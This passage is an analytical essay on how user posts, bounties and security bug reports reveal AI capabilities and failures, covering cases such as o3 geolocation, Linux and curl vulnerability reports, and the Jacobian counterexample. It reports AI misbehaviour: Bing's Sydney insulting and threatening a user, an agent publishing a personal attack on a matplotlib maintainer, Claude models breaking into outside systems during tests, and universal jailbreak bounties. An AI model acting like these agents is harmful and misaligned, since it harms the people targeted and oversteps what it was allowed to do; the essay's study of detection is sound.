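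METR also objected that Anthropic had very limited evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ended up believing that, with better software and tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, so the final count of zero may partly reflect how the company asked.

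### Paying for reports

A developer can make silence more informative by paying people to report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes such payments for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The company was particularly concerned about jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It offered up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and had more than 100 active hackers a month looking for them. It also hired firms to search hidden parts of the internet, including black markets. Bounties like these increase both the number of attempts and the chance that successful hackers report what they found.

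Anthropic wrote that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, when it introduced upgraded filters and the payments. This is fairly good evidence for a narrow claim, because "publicly known" meant that an ordinary internet search would easily find the jailbreak. The hired firms had not found any in private online spaces either, but Anthropic conceded that they might not have gotten into the right ones.

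Over the same period, the paid hackers and other outside testers did find jailbreaks, although most seemed to make the model's answers worse. The lack of public reports therefore did not mean the filters had no weaknesses, since skilled people found some when they had a reason to look for them and tell the company.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Another reason for caution came later in 2026, when Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests that had unintended internet access. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

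thezvi cites these intrusions against the August report's suggestion that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The objection is a good one. The intrusions happened in tests, so they reveal nothing about how often users post, but the company had the transcripts and still took months to recognise what was in them. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour so far from what it intended.

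A gap in safeguards can go unnoticed for even longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted eleven months. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its risk rating from the "very low" it had published in February to "low", and to expect other problems it did not know about.

A developer could argue more convincingly from a lack of user reports if it checked how well its reporting channels work. Anthropic (2025) listed user reports among its safeguards in an October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It said that none of these safeguards provided strong assurance alone, but that nothing it had observed through them called its findings into question. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and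 share them with reviewers, so that finding no concerning incidents would be stronger evidence.

Records of minor incidents would help a company estimate how often users report problems, even if none of the incidents was dangerous. If the company found 200 cases in its logs in which a model had deleted the wrong files, and users had reported ten of them, the reporting rate for that kind of incident would be 5%. The rate for break-ins would probably be lower, because users who commit them, unlike users who have lost files, don't want help.

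## Individual cases of discovery, missed warning and false claim

A medical case report describes a single patient in detail. An analyst can study well-known posts about AI models in the same way, asking what the user posted, who checked it, how long the check took and what it showed. Of six such cases between 2022 and 2026, only one, about a flaw in Linux, comes close to a dangerous capability. The other five are still useful because people managed to check some of them but not the rest.

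### A chatbot that locates photographs

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 16 April 2025. Dan Q's *ChatGPT beats GeoGuessr* (2025) appeared the next day. GeoGuessr is a game in which players work out where a street-level photograph was taken.

Soon afterwards the journalist Kelsey Piper posted that o3 had correctly named a beach in Monterey, California, from a picture with no obvious landmark. She linked to the transcript, but o3's explanation relied on details such as the colour of the sand, and commenters suspected that the model might have read location data hidden in the file, used earlier chats to work out where Piper lived, or traced her internet address. Their suspicion was reasonable. Willison (2025) wrote in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* that he had to switch off ChatGPT's memory before testing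 o3, because it would otherwise use his previous conversations.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to rule out these tricks in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. One picture came from Google Street View, and the rest were his own unpublished photographs. He removed the hidden data by screenshotting and re-saving each picture, and he flipped the pictures so that o3 could not easily match them to Street View. All but one of the pictures came from more than a thousand miles from where he was.

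| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks with a home-made flag | North of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| College dorm room | Rohnert Park, California | Columbus, Ohio, offered only as an example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
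| Close-up of a brown river | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges in India |
| Suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander concluded that Piper's result was neither cheating nor coincidence. The model gave two good answers out of six, on pictures that he thought nobody could place. The Nepal answer was the most impressive and the one readers questioned most. One reader pointed out, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, that the spot is close to Everest Base Camp, where people who carry flags up mountains tend to go. The model may therefore have made an educated guess about hikers rather than recognised the rocks. That would still be a real ability, though narrower than Piper's followers might have imagined. Other users' tests were consistent with this explanation. The model did very well on much-photographed tourist sites, but one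 guess elsewhere was 3,800 km out.

Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, played five rounds against o3. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) reports that o3 narrowly won, although its guess was closer than Patterson's in only two rounds. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image files, and o3 noticed that they did not match the scenery. Alexander thought the contest was too easy to reveal much, because about half the pictures contained signs with place names.

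The prompt mattered here too. Piper used a very long one that gave the model a fixed procedure and warned it about its usual mistakes. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, o3 played much worse without such a prompt. A tester who only asked where a picture came from could have underestimated the ability, and it took an enthusiastic user to write the better prompt.

The informal tests took a week or two and left little doubt that the ability was real, but they did not show that OpenAI had missed it. Its staff may have already known about the ability and decided it was not dangerous enough to hold back, although it could clearly help a stalker.

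### A flaw in the Linux kernel

The second discovery came from a security researcher, Heelan (2025), who describes it in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had been looking for flaws in the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network. He had already found one himself, and he used it to test how well o3 could find flaws.

He ran the same request 100 times. The model found the known flaw in 8 runs, wrongly concluded in 66 that the code had no flaw, and produced 28 false alarms. (These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off.) An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

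Heelan describes this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are too small to support that. If both models had a true success rate of 5.5%, a gap of five or more successes would appear in about one comparison in six. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 8 and 0.

Heelan then gave o3 a harder version of the task, with several times as much code, and ran it another 100 times. o3 found the known flaw only once, but while reading the other results, Heelan came across a report of a similar flaw he had not known about. He estimated that there were about 50 useless reports for every useful one. According to Tech Monitor, the new flaw was officially confirmed on 20 May 2025, two days before Heelan published his account and less than five weeks after o3's release.

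A reader objected that Heelan had made the discovery himself, while sorting through the model's mistakes. The objection has some merit, because Heelan knew the software well, chose what to show the model and could tell a real flaw from a plausible false alarm. A beginner with the same 100 answers might have believed all of them or none. The case therefore shows what o3 could do with an expert checking its work, which is a weaker capability than finding flaws unaided. Still, the model described a flaw that Heelan had missed, and its report made him realise that his proposed repair for the first flaw was incomplete.

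Heelan replied that if someone can check the answers, it does not matter that 99% of them are nonsense. This also applies to an attacker, who can discard fifty false alarms as easily as a researcher can.

His counts are as valuable as the discovery, because few users publish their failures and even fewer count them. At one success per hundred runs, a tester who tried the harder task ten times would have had about a 10% chance of seeing a success.

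### Two claims about famous mathematics problems

In October 2025 several OpenAI employees posted about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, enlarged the claim to "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

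Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he does not know of a paper with the solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he was unaware of. Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, according to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025).

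The claim was false, but GPT-5 had located existing solutions in the literature. Finding an obscure paper that answers a question in different terminology is difficult, and Bloom called the model's literature searching useful and impressive. The word "found" was misleading because it can mean either discovering a proof or locating one. The Decoder reported that Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still wrote that it had "found solutions". Anyone who had asked to see the solutions would have learned within minutes that other people had written them.

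Models can now do far more than this embarrassment suggests. Nine months later, one helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, one of the best-known conjectures in algebra. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample. He worded the report very casually, and Monash Lens took the title *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* from it.

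The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers, combine them by adding and multiplying, and give back the same quantity of numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the map is reversible in the neighbourhood of every point. The conjecture said that the whole map must then be reversible too, so two different inputs could never give the same output. Alpöge's counterexample works on three numbers:

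F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
 y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not reversible. A reader can check these outputs by hand. For the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer, but ordinary algebra software can compute it in seconds.

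The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. But more than a thousand terms have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, and Tao thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

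Confirming the counterexample took less than a day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated 20 July, reports a check of the map in Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Others posted checks in Lean, a similar program, the same day.

Alpöge was not an ordinary user, and his employer benefits when its model looks brilliant. Neither fact affects the mathematics, because people can check the formula without trusting him. But the formula doesn't show who found it, just as a working exploit doesn't show whether a model or a person wrote it. The belief that Claude did most of the work still depends on Alpöge's account, so someone who wanted to measure Claude's ability would also need the transcript.

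The case also shows a risk of using a language model to screen reports. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. A screening program that relied on what the model had learned in training would have rejected a true report, and this mistake is more likely when the discovery is more surprising. The same program could have confirmed the claim by running the calculation.

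### A warning on a Microsoft forum

On 23 November 2022 a user in India, posting as Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. It had become rude after Gupta compared it unfavourably with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered "You cannot report me to anyone" and added that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

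The support agent who replied did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It was, although hardly anyone outside the company could have known. Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot about eleven weeks later, in February 2023. Within days users were posting similar exchanges, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published one in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and said it loved him.

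Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote on 19 February that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, who worked at a data-mapping company, drew attention to Gupta's post. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

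Nobody outside Microsoft could fully verify the post. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, wrote that Fortune could not independently confirm the chatbot's replies, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus at first thought the thread was a hoax. The post was credible because Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020, and because the replies closely resembled those that thousands of people could now get themselves. The thread's date also mattered, because by late February anyone could have faked a similar post by imitating the published exchanges.

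The post was evidence only of a propensity, and that evidence was limited. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta had also become aggressive, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it. One provoked exchange could not show how often Sydney turned hostile, but it could have prompted Microsoft to look for similar sessions and try long, heated conversations before the launch. Microsoft limited chat length in February, after saying that very long sessions could confuse the model.

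Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. He may be right, but a user had already discovered this one outside the lab and reported it in writing on the company's website. The warning failed because it reached someone who did not recognise the product's codename and apparently had no reason to pass the complaint on. The forum has since gone offline, and Willison later added a note to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) that only an archived copy of the thread remains.

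### An agent whose owner was unknown

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting software matplotlib, reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an AI agent had publicly attacked him. The agent, named MJ Rathbun, had proposed a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published an angry post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

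Anyone could read the post, so nobody doubted that the attack had happened, but its cause was uncertain. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, and no company could look up the session. Shambaugh did not know who owned the agent, which model it used or what instructions it had. He thought it had probably acted by itself, but a person could have ordered the attack or written the post itself.

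Shambaugh asked for help, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to reconstruct the agent's activity from public records. The records showed that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared 8 hours after the start. A person would have had trouble keeping up that pace by hand, but the records could not rule out that someone had given the agent the idea for the attack. Shambaugh published the data for others to examine. He also asked the owner to come forward and prove ownership by posting a secret code from one of the agent's accounts.

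Someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator within about a week. He described the project as a social experiment, said he had sent the agent only very short messages, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. He also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and not back down. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

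This made an autonomous attack more plausible by showing how ordinary instructions might have led to one. After the disclosure, Shambaugh put the probability that the agent had acted without direction at 75%, that the operator had directed it at 20%, and that a person had only pretended to be an agent at 5%. Those odds seem sensible. The agent had separately published a nearly identical copy of its personality file, which supports the operator's story. But the operator stayed anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down his part and released no logs of what he had told the agent.

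A developer would still have learned little about its own model. The operator had switched between several models from different companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats this detail but does not identify the model that wrote the attack, and Shambaugh could not identify it either. The episode is therefore good evidence that an agent given mildly combative instructions can behave this way, but it is nearly useless for comparing different models' propensities.

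A human impostor was plausible. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as full of people posing as impressive machines. Press coverage of the attack also introduced errors. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the site's story because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. Although the attack was real, an analyst who relied on that story would have had false evidence about it.

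### Why some reports were easier to trust

| Case | Time to the first real check | What the checkers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Photo location | About a week | The same model and their own pictures |
| Linux flaw | Before publication | The source code |
| Erdős problems | A few days at most | The papers GPT-5 had found |
| Jacobian conjecture | Less than a day | An explicit formula |
| Bing chatbot | About three months | An old thread and similar replies from the new product |
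| Matplotlib attack | About a week | Public activity records, then an anonymous account |

The most trustworthy reports had a result that strangers could check without relying on the person who posted it. A false claim would almost never pass such a check, so passing is strong evidence that the claim is true. The formula and the Linux flaw could be checked this way, and so, to a lesser degree, could the photo claim, because anyone with a subscription could try it. The matplotlib case was harder to check because the disputed part, what the operator had told the agent, was in private messages.

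When nobody can repeat a result, the best remaining evidence is a full record of the session. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected both public links to chatbot conversations and screenshots. A link usually contains much more of the conversation and, according to the paper, cannot be doctored. A screenshot can show an agent at work outside a chat window, and the user often adds an explanation. Even a link may leave out things that influenced the answer. Piper, for example, shared a link to her conversation, but readers still had to wonder what o3 remembered about her.

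Reporting failures also helped. Alexander's four poor results and Heelan's many false alarms made their successes more believable and gave readers some idea of the limits. Weil's post had no such detail.

The reporter's standing was a poor guide to whether a report was accurate. A vice-president of OpenAI was wrong about his own company's model, while an unknown forum user who misspelled the chatbot's name was right. Expertise helped Heelan and Bloom recognise what they were seeing, but it did not stop OpenAI's researchers from accepting a claim they wanted to believe. In the Erdős and matplotlib cases, the retelling was less accurate than the original, so an analyst should go back to the first post. The analyst should also save a copy, since Weil's post and Microsoft's forum both disappeared.

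A strict rule against unverifiable reports would have excluded Gupta's complaint, the most useful warning of the six. The complaint lacked nearly everything that makes a report convincing, but Microsoft could easily have searched its own records for the conversation. A weak report can be worth following up when the recipient can check it with little effort.

These cases cannot provide a success rate, because striking cases are more likely to become known. People shared the photo guesses that seemed like magic, but had less reason to share *Guessing Locations (poorly) With AI*, in which a user tried the same thing with o3 and found the results "far from wild". Gupta's thread became important only after the new Bing had made headlines. Nobody has counted the false alarms on the same forum that looked equally serious, so it is impossible to say how many Microsoft's staff would have had to read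 to find Gupta's thread.

News coverage is biased in the same direction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that it favours events that are new, emotional or about a particular person. A machine insulting a volunteer meets all three criteria. An analyst who wants to know what share of reports are correct needs a collection that also includes the dull and mistaken ones.

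## Security bug reports as a measure of AI hacking ability

Anyone can read the code of an open-source software project and report a security flaw in it, and the maintainers have to check each report. Many reporters now use AI models to find flaws, so the maintainers' records of these reports are also an indirect measure of how good the models have become at this part of hacking.

The most detailed records come from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and his security team publish rejected reports as well as accepted ones. When they confirm a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), they give it a number in an international catalogue called CVE.

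### False reports swamp curl

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019, and it offered between $500 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Six years later Stenberg, who posts as bagder, counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed another 104 (20%) as ordinary bugs. It had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written with AI.

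The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities then fell sharply. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) put the share at about 5% for the first half of 2025, when about two reports arrived each week and a fifth were AI slop. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report from May 2025 that looked convincing and included a log from a debugging tool. The report named a function that did not exist in curl, and the log was fake.

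The confirmation rate fell because careless people were using AI, so the rate was a poor guide to what careful people could do with AI. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg mentioned that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. But over the next two weeks, according to his emails of 20 and 27 December, the team confirmed only one of the 21 reports it received through HackerOne, its reporting platform. By February 2026, AI tools had helped Stenberg find more than 100 bugs that his other methods had missed.

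### The real reports arrive

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Only eight arrived in February, one of them real, as Stenberg's email of 27 February 2026 records. When curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, new reports came in immediately. By his email of 18 April the team was receiving one every 20 hours on average. A few days later, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he put the volume at about double that of 2025 and the confirmation rate at 15–16%.

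Another large batch arrived in November 2026. The project had signed up for a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source code, and the first scan claimed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Because curl had asked for the scan, these were not organic user reports.

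| Period | Reports received | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to spring 2025 | Fewer than 2 a week | 15% | 20% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Unknown |
| Spring 2026 | About 8 a week | 15–16% | About 43% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

The scan's 11% is too close to 15% to show a decline. If the true rate were 15%, a batch of 45 would contain five or fewer vulnerabilities almost one time in three.

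The rise in spring 2026 is much too large to dismiss this way. If the number of reports doubled and the confirmed share went from 5% to 15%, the team was receiving about six times as many real vulnerabilities as in 2025. Eight reports a week at 15% is a little over one vulnerability a week. This is roughly consistent with curl's publication record. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg expected the project to reach 30 published vulnerabilities before the middle of the year. He was also receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, when the confirmation rate was about the same.

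Almost all of these flaws were minor. Until September 2026, the most recent high-severity curl vulnerability dated from October 2023. Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner, reported the next one, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely because it depended on so many conditions. Still, an AI developer's employee, rather than an ordinary user, reported the most serious flaw in the series.

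### The Linux kernel follows the same course

Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, described the traffic on the kernel's private mailing list for security reports in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to about ten a week, and Tarreau blamed the whole increase on AI slop. Since the beginning of 2026, the list had been getting five to ten reports a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

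Tarreau's figures are rougher than curl's. He gave no confirmation rate, and his total included many duplicates, so the number of separate flaws rose by less than the number of reports. Still, the list clearly changed, going from three reports a week to at least five a day.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, noticed the same change. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), he complained of receiving about one hallucinated report a week. In late March 2026 he told an interviewer, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," which would put the change in late February. He didn't know the cause but guessed that the tools had passed some turning point. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026) also describes his experiment, in which a crude prompt produced 60 supposed problems with fixes. About two-thirds of the fixes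 were right, and the others still pointed to a fairly real problem.

Other maintainers dated the change differently. A maintainer of systemd, another central part of many Linux systems, said the quality of reports had risen sharply late in 2025. The comment came in a discussion that hanno (2026), a writer with experience of security flaws, started on the day of the interview. Stenberg dated the change at curl to about March. Steady improvement in AI could explain all three dates, because each project would notice it only when most reports about its own code became correct.

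### Why duplicates suggest a widespread ability

Tarreau also mentioned that every day different people were reporting the same bug, which he had never seen before 2026. At the end of April, Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were sending duplicate reports within the few days it took to add a fix. The kernel's documentation, which Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes, warns that bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

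Some duplicates would occur by chance. If n reports each pick a flaw at random from N possible ones, the expected number of matching pairs is:

Expected matches = (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2) ÷ N

Fifty reports a week, which is within Tarreau's range, make 1,225 possible pairs. If the kernel contained 1,000 findable flaws, about one pair a week would describe the same flaw. For that to happen nearly every day, there would have to be only about 200 findable flaws. The kernel surely contains more than that, since its maintainers fix hundreds in every version. Most likely, the tools lead people to the same flaws first.

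Copying is an unlikely cause, because people who write to a private list cannot see what others have sent. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* gives this lack of visibility as one reason the list had become so hard to manage. But the reporters may have reacted to the same news. Stenberg noticed that whenever curl announced new vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers immediately used AI to look for similar mistakes. Such an announcement would explain why the reports arrived together, though each reporter would still need a tool good enough to find the flaw.

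This makes duplicates useful evidence of how far an ability has spread. If only one company's unreleased model could find a flaw, an outsider would be very unlikely to report the same flaw within days. Two such reports show that at least two groups have the ability, and many others may have found the flaw without reporting it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May 2026 that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret." He was probably right to assume that attackers could find them too, although the list doesn't record what attackers have found.

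The matching reports may all come from one popular model, but other evidence suggests that several developers' models have the ability. For example, TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. Duplicates also mainly provide evidence about flaws that are fairly easy for AI to find. A rare and more dangerous ability would more likely produce a single report of a flaw that everyone else's tools had missed.

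### Did the maintainers notice first?

| Date | Maintainers | AI developers and testers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI tools have found all three of curl's pending vulnerabilities | |
| February 2026 | Reports to the kernel improve, by Kroah-Hartman's later account | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Late March | Kroah-Hartman and Tarreau describe the change publicly | Anthropic's search for flaws in Firefox is already public |
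| 7 April | | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access |
| 22 April | Stenberg publishes curl's new figures | |
| 6 May | curl receives its first Mythos scan | |

The kernel maintainers described the change about two weeks before Anthropic warned the public about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Few people had access to Mythos, so it cannot have caused much of the rise they saw. Stenberg wrote in his email of 24 April 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had used it on curl. The reports reflected models that anyone could already buy and provided no warning about Mythos itself.

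Opus 4.6 came out at about the right time to explain Kroah-Hartman's date, but the match is suggestive at best. He did not name a model, and both the better reports to systemd and curl's December discoveries came before the model's release.

Before the maintainers spoke up, Anthropic had noticed that its models could find real flaws. Its work with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was already public, but hanno had not been impressed because he thought that he could also find plenty of bugs in Firefox with unlimited money and a team of top experts. He changed his mind when good reports began appearing in many other projects. The maintainers' evidence was valuable because it showed that people outside the AI companies could get similar results, which a company's own demonstration cannot show.

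AISI had been testing AI models' hacking ability since 2023 and in April 2026 described it as already improving rapidly, so official testers were not surprised either.

The curl figures became convincing more slowly. In his email of 13 March 2026, Stenberg wrote only that AI slop "may have dropped" and that it was too early to draw conclusions. A week later, the team had received six reports and rejected four. The next month's emails record ten reports in one week and seven in another, with only one of the seven confirmed. With so few reports, an analyst watching curl alone could hardly have been confident of a change before Anthropic's announcement.

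### Other explanations for the rise

Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who sent false reports hoping for money. That alone would raise the confirmation rate, but not the number of real vulnerabilities reported. If curl received about four reports a week in 2025 and 5% were real, it got one real vulnerability every five weeks. Removing every false report would not change that number, but by spring 2026 the team was getting more than one real vulnerability a week.

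Projects that had not followed curl's example also saw the change. Stenberg asked other maintainers on Mastodon, and people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, confirmed the trend. This was an informal poll, and maintainers who were receiving many reports had the most reason to answer. When someone asked what curl had done to improve the quality, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). curl had in fact stopped paying rewards and changed platforms twice, but the other projects' experience mostly supports him.

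The reporting channel affected the number of reports. *curl security moves again* (2026) notes that reports had "dried out substantially" while curl was on GitHub, and Stenberg suspected that some reporters had not yet worked out where to send them. In July 2026 the team closed the channel for a month to rest, which left a gap in the data. Neither quiet period shows that AI ability declined.

Increased effort is a more serious alternative. In March Stenberg set one AI code analyser to its maximum and got almost 100 issues to investigate. He thought 80–90% of them were accurate. In early June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. Stenberg reported in an email of 12 June 2026 that this had produced 22 issues, one of them confirmed as a vulnerability by then. Someone willing to spend time or money could have got either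 result without a new model.

A rise in the price of AI models could also cut the number of reports while the models remained just as capable. When reports to curl stopped for several days in late April, Stenberg wondered, half in jest, whether AI tokens had become too expensive. Someone in hanno's discussion asked whether people would still search this hard if AI companies stopped subsidising their models.

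However, more effort cannot explain everything. People also sent curl more reports in 2025, but those reports were far less accurate. A few individuals can compare their own work before and after using AI. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) quotes him as saying he had never found such a flaw before. His employer benefits from the story and he presumably had plenty of computing power, but he was already an expert, so skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

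Better scaffolding, the software around a model, could also have raised the quality of the reports. Services such as AISLE and ZeroPath use AI to search code, and other researchers build their own tools. Bug reports reflect the combined ability of the model and its scaffolding. A developer deciding whether one model needs stronger safeguards has to know which part improved, but someone who wants to know what attackers can do may not care, since attackers can use such tools too.

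Reporters rarely supply that information. Stenberg says they seldom name the AI tool or model they used, and that the team does not care. Anthropic did not tell him exactly which model runs its scanner. Heelan, who named o3 and counted its failures, was an exception. By November 2026, AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, so analysts no longer have purely human reports for comparison.

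The definition of a vulnerability has also changed. *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that 20 years earlier the curl project fixed many smaller problems as ordinary bugs. The project later began to count more of them as vulnerabilities, but in 2026 it raised the standard again for low-severity flaws, so the team might have accepted a report in April that it would reject in November.

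One way to avoid this problem is to count every report that identifies a real defect, whether or not it is a security problem. These made up 35% of reports over the first six years, about 58% in the earlier part of 2026, and 91% in Anthropic's scan. A change in which bugs count as vulnerabilities cannot cause such a rise. The 91% figure comes from a professional service, so it is not a fair measure of ordinary reporters, but the increase from 35% to 58% is still large.

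Finally, the number of reports depends on how many flaws remain. *Significant raise of reports* (rgmoore, 2026) quotes Tarreau's suspicion that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, and so clearing an old backlog. Stenberg had seen earlier tools find many bugs at first and then fewer, after curl adopted code analysers about 15 years ago and fuzzing (feeding a program unusual input to make it fail) about five years later. Reports could therefore decline even while AI continues to improve.

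### How the reports compare with controlled tests

Controlled tests avoid several of these problems, because the testers name the model, limit its budget and count its failures. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Mythos completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. These results are consistent with the maintainers' view that AI improved greatly between spring 2025 and spring 2026. They also show a difference between Mythos and Opus 4.6 that could not be seen in bug reports.

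Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit for it, which helps explain what the bug reports leave out. The review combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

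Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos had brought a leap in the ability to find flaws. No benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to distinguish the best models, so Epoch AI counted published vulnerabilities from 21 organisations. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Epoch AI suspected that Mythos's main advantages here were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

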